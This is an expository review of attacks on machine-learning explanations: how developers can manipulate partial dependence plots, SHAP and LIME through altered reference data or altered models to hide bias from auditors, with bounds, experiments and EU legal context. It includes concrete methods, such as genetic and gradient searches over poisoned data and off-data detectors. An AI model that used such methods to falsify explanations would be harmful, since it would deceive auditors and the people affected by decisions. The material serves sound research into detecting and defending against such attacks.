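# Attacks on Global Explanations of Machine-Learning Models and Their Effects on Local Explanations

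## Global and local explanations, and who can alter them

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, who gets bail and which patients get extra care, but most are too complex for people to see the reasons for their decisions. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have therefore built methods to describe how a trained model behaves. A global explanation summarises that behaviour over a whole dataset or input space, for instance as a ranking of features by importance. A local explanation describes why the model gave its output for a single input.

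Either kind of explanation can be false, whether by accident or because someone has deliberately falsified it. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 papers on such attacks and on defences against them. Some attacks make a global explanation misdescribe the model, typically to hide its reliance on a feature such as sex or race. Many global explanations are averages of the same quantities that serve as local explanations, so falsifying the global explanation sometimes alters the explanations that individuals receive, though in other cases it leaves them unchanged.

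### A credit model seen from two sides

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a formula that outsiders cannot see. Everyone starts with 50 points, gains one for each thousand euros of yearly income, loses two for each thousand euros of debt, and loses another 15 if they are under 25 years old. The bank lends to anyone who scores 55 or more. A real credit model would have many more features and no formula simple enough for a reader to grasp, but this example keeps the arithmetic short.

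An auditor wants to know whether the bank penalises young people. The bank provides a chart of average score against age, computed on last year's applicants. Those applicants earned 40,000 euros and owed 10,000 on average, and one in five was under 25. The chart shows an obvious 15-point step, from 55 for ages below 25 to 70 for everyone older.

A rejected applicant instead sees an explanation of their own score. The applicant is 22, earns 36,000 euros, owes 13,000 and scored 45, against an average of 67. The bank's letter splits the 22-point shortfall into 4 points for income, 6 for debt and 12 for age. Each of these three numbers is an attribution, a statement of how much one feature contributed to one output. Age was decisive, because at 30 the same person would have scored 60 and got the loan.

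### The methods

The auditor's chart is a partial dependence (PD) plot. To draw it, the bank takes the *n* people in its reference data, meaning the dataset over which an explanation method averages. It sets one feature *j* to a value *v* for all of them, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

Here *f* is the model and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for everything about person *i* except feature *j*. Without the averaging, the same operation gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which traces one person's predicted output as one feature varies:

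$$ICE_{i,j}(v) = f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

A PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. The rejected applicant's curve is at 45 below age 25 and at 60 above it, and every other applicant's curve has the same 15-point step because the penalty for youth does not depend on anything else. If the bank penalised youth only in applicants with debts, applicants without debts would have flat curves, and the PD curve would have a step that matches no applicant's curve.

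Setting everyone's age to 22 creates unrealistic combinations of features, such as a 22-year-old with the salary and mortgage of a 58-year-old manager. Combinations that explanation methods feed to the model but that hardly occur in real data are called off-data points. They leave explanations open to manipulation, because a developer can choose what the model does on them without changing any real decision. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots largely avoid off-data points. To make an ALE plot, the analyst divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, measures how much the output changes across each interval for the people whose values fall inside it, and adds up the average changes. Permutation importance gives a number instead of a curve. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the people in the data and records how much worse the model predicts. This shuffling also creates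 off-data points.

The simplest local method is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at one person's input. It can mislead badly, as in the bank's model, where the gradient for age at 22 is zero because the score does not change between 22 and 23. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) varies the person's features at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that gives most weight to the variations closest to the original. The fitted model's coefficients are the explanation.

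SHAP divides the difference between one output and a reference output among the features using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. It adds the features one at a time, credits each with the change in output it causes, and averages the credit over every possible order. Features not yet added still need values. The interventional version of SHAP, which produced the figures in the bank's letter, draws these values from the reference data without regard to the features already added. A conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another, which they rarely are in credit data.

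One form of global SHAP averages the absolute size of SHAP attributions over many people. In the bank's model, age lowers the score by 12 points for the fifth of applicants who are young and raises it by 3 points for the rest, relative to the average prediction, so the global SHAP value for age is 4.8 points.

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of if-then rules, that someone trains to imitate a complex model and then offers as a description of it. It can cover the whole population or, as in LIME, only cases similar to one person's.

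### Three places to attack

All of these explanations come from a model and a method, and all but the gradient also need reference data. A developer can change any of the three. Baniecki and Biecek sort the published attacks by whether the attacker alters the data, the model or the explanation itself.

Changing the data can take very little effort. Suppose the bank computes SHAP against only applicants under 25, chosen so that their average income and debt match those of the full group. The reference score falls from 67 to 55, the rejected applicant's shortfall shrinks to 10 points, and the part due to age drops to zero, because everyone in the comparison receives the same age penalty. If the bank also averages its attributions over only these applicants, age drops to zero in the global ranking. The model and everyone's scores are unchanged. The PD plot would still show the 15-point step,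 so whether an attack succeeds depends on which method the auditor uses.

Changing the model takes more work. A developer can retrain it to make nearly the same predictions but yield different explanations, or can exploit the fact that some explanation methods test the model on inputs unlike the real data. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack of the second kind, in which Slack and colleagues trained a detector to separate real inputs from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The system used the biased model for real people but returned harmless output for artificial inputs, so the explanations looked fair while the decisions stayed biased.

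The third option is to falsify the description without changing the model or data. The bank could publish a rule list under which it rejects people with short credit histories and high debts. Most young people have short credit histories, so the rules would reproduce most of the real decisions without mentioning age. Baniecki and Biecek point out that correlation between features makes different, equally accurate descriptions possible.

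A developer may not need to falsify anything at this third point. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Because unaltered methods disagree this much, a developer can run several and report whichever result looks best.

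These attacks differ from the better-known adversarial examples, in which someone alters an input slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, so that the model gets it wrong. An attack on a local explanation changes the explanation but keeps the prediction the same. In one example reproduced by Baniecki and Biecek, an invisibly altered photograph of a dog is still classified as a dog, but the explanation highlights different parts of the picture. An attack on a global explanation doesn't require changing anyone's input. The attacker is usually different too, such as a bank that doctors an audit to mislead the people checking it, rather than an applicant who doctors a form to get a loan.

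The distinction is not strict. Noppel and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, built hidden triggers into image classifiers. These triggers change the prediction and also control the explanation, either replacing it with a false one that hides the change or keeping the original.

### Who has access to what

The developer builds the model, holds the training data and normally chooses the reference data and the explanation method. The deployer, EU law's term for the company that uses the model, may be a different firm, but in the running example the bank is both. A party with both roles can attack at all three points.

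An auditor may be a regulator, an outside firm or the bank's own risk department, and auditors' access varies widely. An auditor with the least access only reads a report that the developer wrote. With more access, it can send inputs to the model and see the outputs, and with more still, it can draw its own reference sample and run its own methods. An auditor who could draw a sample would notice that the bank had kept only the young applicants. Public authorities often start with documents alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request the documentation that the Act requires. They must ask the market surveillance authority for it, and that authority can ask the company.

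The person affected by a decision has the least information. They see that decision and perhaps one explanation, but not the model, the reference data or the letters other people received. Le Merrer and Trédan studied this situation, in which a user asks a remote service to explain its decisions and the provider answers with explanations drawn from a more presentable model. Baniecki and Biecek report that, in these experiments, a user would have needed an impractically large number of queries to detect the deception.

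### The legal right to an individual explanation

In the EU, the rejected applicant can demand an explanation under several overlapping laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had turned away after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz notizen. A letter computed from a doctored model or sample would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

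The new Consumer Credit Directive adds a right specific to lending. When a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8), in Lawplayer's copy of the text, entitles the consumer to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that this includes credit scoring of individuals. They read the article as somewhat broader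 than the GDPR, covering any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome. The right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it.

The amended timetable does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, and until then its right to an explanation probably applies to few decisions. The amending regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in service by that date unless their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. For a loan applicant in December 2026, the relevant rules are the GDPR and the consumer credit rules. Article 86 also does not prescribe an explanation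 method, so the company chooses one.

### Why falsify the global explanation

To falsify its local explanations, a bank with 100,000 applicants a year would have to alter a great many letters, each addressed to someone who knows their own income and debts and may go to court. The global explanation is a single document covering all applicants. The bank chooses when to prepare it, and a reviewer reads it when deciding whether the model is acceptable. Although most published attacks target local explanations, a developer who wants a biased model to pass review has good reason to start with the global one.

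In the literature, fairwashing means presenting an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, regard this risk as inherent in every post-hoc explanation and argue that such explanations can never certify a model's reasoning as fair. Checking only the outcomes can also miss unfair reasoning. In their example, two applicants who differ only in their protected group both get the loan, and only the local explanations reveal that the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other.

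The individual letters therefore provide some evidence about the audit. If the bank uses its sample of young applicants only for the auditor's ranking, the ranking shows no effect of age, while the rejected applicant's letter still attributes 12 points to age. Anyone with both documents could see the conflict, but the auditor has only the ranking and the applicant has only the letter. If the bank also uses the sample for its letters, age disappears from both documents, so they agree, and the applicant concludes that debt was the main problem. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that such side effects on local explanations could make manipulation easier to detect. In this second case, however, comparing the documents would reveal nothing, and only someone who asked which applicants were in the sample would find the fault.

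## How global explanations are built from the same quantities as local ones

A PD curve is an average of ICE curves, and a SHAP attribution is a combination of PD values. Falsifying one of these quantities therefore often changes others, and fairly simple algebra shows which ones.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

The bank can change a PD curve only by changing the underlying ICE curves or by changing whose curves it averages.

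An ICE curve depends on the model and on one person's features, and on nothing else. If the bank alters the reference data, say by dropping some applicants or editing their debts, the PD curve may move, but every real applicant's own curve stays where it was. If the bank instead alters the model and keeps the reference data, the ICE curves have to move, on average by at least as much as the PD curve does:

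$$|PD'_j(v) - PD_j(v)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |ICE'_{i,j}(v) - ICE_{i,j}(v)|$$

Primes mark values after the change. The right-hand side can be much larger than the left, because individual changes in opposite directions cancel in the mean. For example, a new model that raises half the curves by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2 leaves the PD curve unchanged.

Honest retraining has a similar effect. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a developer refits a model on fresh training data, the variance of the PD curve at any feature value is at most the average variance of the individual predictions behind it. So a global curve can look steady from one version of a model to the next while the explanations of individual decisions shift.

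A developer can bend a PD curve by choosing the reference data only if the model has interactions, as most complex models do. Suppose a feature has no interactions, meaning that its effect on the output is the same whatever the person's other features are. The ICE curves then all have the same shape at different heights, so averaging over a different set of people can only move the PD curve up or down. This is why the bank's plot kept its 15-point step even with the sample of young applicants. Heiß and colleagues showed mathematically that once the analyst centres the PD curve, so that only its shape counts, the choice of sample adds no variance for such a feature. They checked this on a known function with samples of 10 to a million people. The error was negligible at every sample size for a feature without interactions, and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*n* for one with interactions.

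### SHAP attributions as differences between PD values

Once interventional SHAP has added a set *S* of features, the expected output is the average over the reference data with those features held at this person's values. That is simply partial dependence for several features at once, evaluated at this person. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, used this identity to connect the two levels of explanation. It turns the Shapley formula into a weighted sum of PD differences:

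$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[PD_{S \cup \{j\}}(x) - PD_S(x)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *d* features, and the weights add up to 1. With every feature known, PD is just the model's output for this person, and with none known it is the average output over the reference data, written $PD_\varnothing$. For a model with two features, the sum has only two terms:

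$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[PD_1(x_1) - PD_\varnothing\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1,x_2) - PD_2(x_2)\big]$$

The ordinary PD curve for feature 1 has a weight of one half in the formula. If an attacker changes that curve at this person's value and changes nothing else, the person's attribution changes by half as much. With *d* features the weight is 1/*d*, although an attack that changes the single-feature curve will normally change some of the multi-feature terms too.

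Hiabu and colleagues also rewrote the sum in a form that is easier to interpret, by splitting the model into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interactions between two or more features. The PD curve for a feature shows its main effect plus the constant. The SHAP attribution contains the same main effect, plus half of every two-feature interaction that includes the feature, a third of every three-feature interaction, and so on. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) applies this relationship in an algorithm that estimates all the PD functions and then extracts SHAP values from them with little extra computation.

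Interactions can make PD and SHAP disagree even when nobody has tampered with anything. Hiabu and colleagues gave the example of a model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The PD curve for $x_1$ is a line with slope 1. Yet for a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the SHAP attribution for $x_1$ is zero, because a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4 cancel. An auditor who treated every such mismatch as fraud would accuse many honest developers.

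PD and SHAP also use different parts of the reference data. The PD curve for age uses the reference people's incomes and debts but overwrites their ages, so their actual ages don't affect it. The SHAP attribution for age compares the applicant's age with the reference people's actual ages. The sample of young applicants could therefore remove age from the rejected applicant's letter without changing the PD plot. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a new background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP approximates. The new attribution is correct for the new distribution, so computing it more precisely would not restore the old one.

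### A worked example

One example is the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, which multiplies two features. In the reference data, the features are independent, with means of 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to $v$ in every row and averaging the outputs gives $PD_1(v) = v \times 1$, a line with slope 1. The curve for $x_2$ is flat at zero because the mean of $x_1$ is zero. The average output is also zero.

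Now suppose someone replaces the reference people with others whose second feature averages −1. The model is the same, but $PD_1(v)$ becomes $-v$, so an auditor reading the new plot would conclude that raising $x_1$ lowers the output.

For a person with the values 2 and 3, the model's output is 6. With the original data, adding $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and adding it last raises it from 0 to 6. The attribution to $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, 4, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the remaining 2. With the new data, adding $x_1$ first lowers the expected output from 0 to −2, while adding it last still raises it from 0 to 6. The attribution to $x_1$ therefore drops to 2, and the attribution to $x_2$ rises to 4. The table also gives the attributions for a person with the values 2 and 0.5.

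| | (2, 3), original data | (2, 3), new data | (2, 0.5), original data | (2, 0.5), new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the PD curve for $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP attribution for $x_1$ | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| SHAP attribution for $x_2$ | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient and ICE slope for $x_1$ | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The PD curve at $x_1 = 2$ fell by 4 and both attributions for $x_1$ fell by half of that, as the two-feature formula requires. For the person at (2, 0.5), this changed the SHAP attribution from positive to negative, even though their ICE curve still slopes upwards and a higher $x_1$ would raise their output. The negative attribution is calculated correctly, because SHAP compares this person with people for whom, on average, a higher $x_1$ lowers the output.

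If the developer used the new reference data only for the auditor's plot, both people would keep their original attributions.

### Averages of attributions

A global SHAP ranking usually rests on the mean absolute attribution of each feature. If the developer computes it honestly, on the same people before and after a change, then

$$G_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{i,j}| \quad\text{and}\quad |G'_j - G_j| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi'_{i,j} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

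The inequality holds because the size of a number can't change by more than the number itself does. If the global importance of sex falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the individual attributions for sex must have changed by at least 0.08 on average, and this change would be visible in a large sample of individual explanations from before and after. The inequality also limits how much a few individual cases can affect the ranking. Altering the attribution of one person in 1,000 by 0.5 moves the mean by at most 0.0005.

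Local explanations can change even when global importance does not. Suppose half the people have an attribution of 0.1 for a feature and the other half have −0.1. If the two halves swap values, every person's attribution changes sign, but the global importance, measured as the mean absolute attribution, stays at 0.1.

It matters just as much that the average covers the same people. In the bank's case, the young-only sample seemed to reduce the global SHAP value for age from 4.8 points to zero. Using that sample as the reference does reduce a young applicant's age attribution from 12 points to zero, but it raises an older applicant's from 3 to 15. Averaged over all applicants, the importance of age would rise to 12 points. It falls to zero only because the bank also leaves the older applicants out of the average, so the inequality no longer applies.

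Some audits keep the attributions' signs when averaging them. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) defines a global Shapley value this way, as a mean over both the people to explain and the people in the reference data. The same inequality holds for signed means, but positive and negative attributions cancel. In the bank's model, the signed mean for age is zero even with unmanipulated data, because a fifth of applicants lose 12 points and the rest gain 3. The paper avoids this cancellation by explaining one group relative to another, such as women relative to men, so that the global values add up to the difference between the groups' average outputs.

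### How far changed data can move an explanation

The identities show which explanations move together but not how far they can go. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derived limits for PD curves. They assumed that the model's output stays between −*B* and *B* for every possible input. If the attacker changes only the data, then

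$$|PD_j(v) - PD'_j(v)| \;\le\; 2B \cdot d_{TV}$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of people that the two distributions place in any one group. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and an attacker who replaces 5% of the people in a dataset moves it by at most 0.05. The proof is short. The change in PD is the model's output multiplied by the change in the density of people, added up over all combinations of the other features. The output is never larger than *B*, and the density changes by twice the total variation distance in all.

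For a model that outputs a probability, *B* is 1, so by this bound, replacing 5% of the people could move the curve by 0.10. The true limit is 0.05, because at worst the attacker replaces people whose output is 0 with people whose output is 1. Baniecki and colleagues tightened their own bound in two other ways. They replaced *B* with the largest output the model can give at the value *v*, and they pointed out that a curve at height 0.5 can't move by more than 0.5 if outputs lie between 0 and 1.

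One of their examples, with numbers added, uses a model that returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the second feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the PD curve at $x_1 = 1$ is 0.5. If the attacker keeps only people with a positive second feature, it rises to 1. The total variation distance between the original and altered data is 0.5, so the general bound would permit a change of 1, but no attacker could achieve a change of more than 0.5 with that much tampering.

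By the same reasoning, each SHAP attribution can change by at most twice as much as the PD values can, because it is a weighted average of differences between two of them. In a model that outputs probabilities, replacing 5% of the reference data changes any attribution by at most 0.10. The averaging inequality extends this limit to global importance, so a bank that wanted to lower a global importance from 0.10 to 0.02, with the same people and model, would have to replace at least 4% of its reference data. Replacing reference data doesn't change ICE curves or gradients.

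For ALE plots, Baniecki and colleagues needed the stronger assumption that the model's slope never exceeds some number *L*. Their bound grows with distance from the left end of the curve because ALE adds up local changes, so any distortion accumulates. The assumption fails for decision trees and for any model with a sudden jump, including the bank's rule about applicants under 25.

### How far a changed model can move an explanation

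When the data stay fixed and the model changes, PD changes by at most the largest difference between the old and new models at any possible input. Conditional dependence has a stricter limit, the largest difference between the models on the domain of the real data. This is because an analyst computes it by averaging the outputs only of people whose actual value is close to *v*, so it uses only realistic inputs. Baniecki and colleagues took both results from *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023), which covers SHAP, LIME and other methods that remove features and record how the output changes.

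An attacker can exploit the gap between the two limits. Two models that agree on every realistic applicant have identical conditional dependence curves, but their PD curves can still differ widely because those curves also depend on the models' outputs at off-data points. Testing accuracy on real cases would not reveal the difference.

Lin and colleagues worked out how the exposure grows with the share of off-data points. Let *Q* be the share of an explanation method's queries that fall in the region where the two models are close, and let ε be the largest difference between the models there. The expected output for any set of known features then differs between the models by at most

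$$\varepsilon\, Q + 2B\,(1-Q)$$

Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, the models differ by at most 0.01 on real data, and 40% of the queries are off-data points. The limit is then 0.006 + 0.8, or about 0.81 on a scale 2 wide. With no off-data points, it would be 0.01. The detector that Slack and colleagues built exploited the term contributed by off-data points, here 0.8, by giving harmless answers to artificial inputs.

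SHAP has the same weakness because its attributions are built from the same expected outputs. Lin and colleagues proved that if an attacker changes a model with *d* features by at most ε at every input, including unrealistic ones, the vector of changes in the attributions has length at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. For 20 features and a difference of 0.01, this is about 0.09. Small changes spread evenly over all inputs therefore do little to fool SHAP, and an attacker needs large changes at inputs that match no real person. Lin and colleagues described their bounds as conservative because they rely on the model's worst behaviour at any input.

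Conditional SHAP closes this gap in the same way as conditional dependence, but it has drawbacks. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, showed that it can give two correlated features similar credit when the model uses only one of them. A bank's model that ignores postcode could appear to use it because postcode is correlated with income. Lin and colleagues found that conditional attributions are more stable than interventional ones when the model changes, but can be less stable when a person's own data change slightly, since that may change which people count as comparable. Taufiq and colleagues proposed a compromise, ManifoldShap, which replaces missing features as interventional SHAP does but discards any combination that a classifier judges to be unrealistic, so its protection depends on that classifier.

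Gradients and ALE plots have a different weak point. They depend on a model's slopes, and two models with almost the same outputs can have very different slopes. The limit that Baniecki and colleagues proved on how much ALE can change when the model changes therefore depends on how much the slopes differ. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 along one feature changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but if the ripple is fine enough, it may change the local gradient at a given person's input by 10. The global ALE curve hardly moves in this case because it adds up the ripple's rises and falls, which largely cancel.

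### Experiments with altered data and randomised weights

The bounds describe worst cases, so Baniecki and colleagues tested what an attacker could achieve in practice. They used pretrained neural networks from OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanation methods. The data experiments covered three datasets: 9,871 credit applications, 768 patients tested for diabetes, and 5,000 synthetic cases. For each network, they explained the most important feature, the least important and one in between, each at a low, middle and high value. They then altered two other influential features in the reference data, using either random noise or a genetic algorithm that searched for the changes that would move the explanation most.

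On the diabetes data, the search changed the explanation drastically in most cases. On the synthetic data it often achieved little, even though the prediction task was simple. On average, PD was more robust than conditional dependence. One likely reason is that conditional dependence averages over fewer people, so each altered record counts for more. Choosing between the two methods is a trade-off, since conditional dependence protects better against a doctored model but PD seems to resist doctored data better. The evidence for PD's advantage is fairly weak because it comes from only three networks and a few values per feature, and the researchers warned that their estimates of total variation distance and conditional distributions are error-prone. The algorithm also attacked each value separately, which is easier than forcing a whole curve into a chosen shape.

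A second experiment changed the models instead of the data. The researchers added random noise to the weights of six networks, one layer at a time starting from the last, and repeated the procedure 20 times. An explanation that describes the model should change when its weights do. PD and conditional dependence changed considerably. Baniecki and colleagues called ALE "more robust (here, in a bad way)" because in many cases its curves barely changed, even when the noise was strong enough to reduce the network's accuracy.

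Lin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in local explanations. When they randomised a network that rates wines, SHAP and other removal-based attributions lost their resemblance to the originals faster than two gradient-based methods did. This is consistent with the later experiment, where the ALE estimates also came from gradients. Stability alone is therefore a poor measure of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. An ALE plot that an attacker can't easily change may also fail to show that the bank has replaced its model.

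### Bounds for samples and for assumed correlations

Total variation distance is awkward for comparing actual samples. Two random samples of 1,000 applicants may have nobody in common, which puts the distance at its maximum of 1 even though the samples are statistically alike. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, replaced it with maximum mean discrepancy, which is small when the people in one sample have close counterparts in the other. They stated that PD values, and any global explanation that averages local ones, change by at most a constant times this discrepancy. The inequality also requires a limit on how widely the data spread, which they did not state. Without that limit, two populations thinly spread over separate ranges can have a small discrepancy by their formula and still produce opposite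 explanations. The inequality is more useful as a guide to choosing good samples. In tests on more than 50 datasets, samples chosen to have a low discrepancy often matched the accuracy of random ones with a half to a third as many people. The researchers also found that random sampling alone can reorder a feature ranking, so a changed ranking doesn't by itself prove that anyone chose the sample dishonestly.

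Conditional methods usually also require a model of how the features depend on one another, which a developer can get wrong or choose to suit a purpose. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) bounds the resulting error for a global measure based on squared prediction differences, in the case where each feature's own distribution is correct and only the assumed dependence between features is wrong. The change in a feature's importance is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true dependence and the assumed one. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. An auditor who insists on conditional attributions to rule out off-data tricks would therefore also need to check the dependence model.

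## Partial dependence plots changed by altering the reference data

If a model has interactions between features, someone who controls the reference data can reshape a PD curve without changing the model. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) presents an attack that does this. Its main example is a model that predicts heart attacks from 13 features, including age, sex and resting blood pressure. The developer has to show an auditor how the model uses age, and supplies the dataset for the PD plot. The developer first alters other columns, such as blood pressure, until the age curve has the desired shape, but leaves the age column unchanged because PD overwrites it.

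### The attack loss

To search for a suitable dataset, the attacker needs a score for each candidate. Baniecki and colleagues call this score the attack loss, and lower is better. If the attacker wants a particular curve *T*, the loss is the mean squared gap between the PD curve and *T* at the *m* feature values on the plot:

$$L_{\text{target}}(X) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}\big[PD_j^{X}(v) - T(v)\big]^2$$

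Here $PD_j^{X}$ is the PD curve for feature *j* computed on dataset *X*. The target might be a falling line for a feature whose true curve rises.

An attacker with no particular target can look for the largest possible change from the curve on the original data, $X_0$. The researchers call this version a robustness check, since an honest developer could also run it to find out how far a plot can bend. Its loss is the same kind of distance with a minus sign:

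$$L_{\text{max}}(X) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}\big[\overline{PD}{}_j^{X}(v) - \overline{PD}{}_j^{X_0}(v)\big]^2$$

The bars mean that each curve has been centred by subtracting its own average height. Without this step, the search can succeed by making all the reference patients look sicker, which lifts the whole curve and leaves its shape almost the same. In 30 runs of the uncentred version on a neural network, the curves mostly shifted up or down. An auditor checking whether risk rises with age would learn the same thing from a shifted curve as from the original.

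### Two ways to search

The first search method is a genetic algorithm that starts with a population of noisy copies of the original dataset. In each round, it makes new candidates by taking some columns from one dataset and the rest from another. It then adds random noise to the candidates, scaled to each column's standard deviation, and computes each candidate's attack loss. Datasets with a low loss are more likely to survive into the next round, and the best few always do. The attacker can keep chosen columns fixed and can replace any value that falls outside its column's original range.

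This method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any type of model, but it needs a great many outputs. In their 2024 study of robustness, Baniecki and colleagues ran it with 100 datasets for 200 rounds. With 1,000 rows of reference data, that would take at least 20 million predictions for each point on the curve. A developer can easily run that many, but an outsider who pays for each query probably can't afford to.

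The second method is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss responds to each number in the dataset. For patient *i* and column *k*, the answer is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial x_{ik}} = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{v}\big[PD_j^{X}(v) - T(v)\big]\,\frac{\partial f(v,\,x_{i,-j})}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Suppose the curve is too high at age 70, and raising this patient's blood pressure would raise the predicted risk at that age. The algorithm then lowers the blood pressure slightly, makes similar adjustments for every other patient and column, and repeats. It is faster than the genetic search, but it requires the slope of the model's output with respect to its inputs, which can be computed for neural networks. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the data.

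The gradient search also starts from a noisy copy of the data. The robustness check requires this noise because, on the original data, the distance from the original curve is zero and so is the gradient of that distance. Baniecki and colleagues found that repeated runs tended to end at two opposite curves. The starting noise probably determines which one, since bending the curve in either direction improves the loss. They advise running the check several times.

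### Age and sex in the heart-disease model

The researchers attacked the PD plot of a support-vector machine, a common type of classifier, and produced two false versions, one in which the predicted risk rises with age and one in which it falls. Each required changing only two of the 13 columns. The researchers suggest that the altered columns can show which features interact with age in the model, in this case resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate.

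They did the same for sex, this time altering three columns. A developer who wanted to hide the model's use of sex could present a dependence of about 0.5 for both sexes. Someone who wanted to make the model look unfair could present a value of about 0.7 instead.

To show how little the data had changed, Baniecki and colleagues reported the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Averaged over the variables, the distance was 0.027 for the rising age curve and 0.021 for the falling one. For sex, it was 0.026 when the attack hid the dependence and 0.023 when the attack exaggerated it.

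These figures probably understate the tampering. If the average covers all 13 columns, the 11 unchanged ones contribute zeros, and the two altered columns behind the rising age curve would have an average distance of about 0.18. The measure also compares one column at a time, so it misses changes in the relationships between columns. Take the model $x_1x_2x_3$, and suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1 for half the people and both −1 for the rest. Their product is always 1, so the PD curve for $x_1$ has slope 1. If an attacker reshuffles the $x_3$ column so that $x_2$ and $x_3$ always have opposite signs, the slope becomes −1. Every column still contains the same values, so the distance is 0.

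### Which models are easiest to attack

Baniecki and colleagues ran the genetic robustness check six times on each of seven types of model. The tasks were the heart data and a synthetic problem known as Friedman's, in which a known formula determines the outcome from five features. The table gives the average squared distance between the original and altered curves. The units differ between columns, so only values in the same column are comparable.

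| Model | Friedman (thousandths) | Heart (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 | 2 |
| Random forest | 152 | 20 |
| Gradient boosting | 127 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 164 | 133 |
| Neural network | 269 | 501 |
| Support-vector machine | 576 | 451 |
| Decision tree | 332 | 798 |

The linear model scores zero on Friedman's problem because it has no interactions. The 2 in the heart column may come from converting a linear score into a probability, which creates slight interactions. The other rankings are rough. For example, the standard deviation across the six runs for the support-vector machine on Friedman's problem was 580, larger than the average.

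The heart results are also small in absolute terms. If they are squared differences in probability, the three largest correspond to a typical shift of two or three percentage points at each age. This is equivalent to tilting a straight line by 7 to 10 percentage points from end to end, which is enough to reverse a shallow curve but not a steep one.

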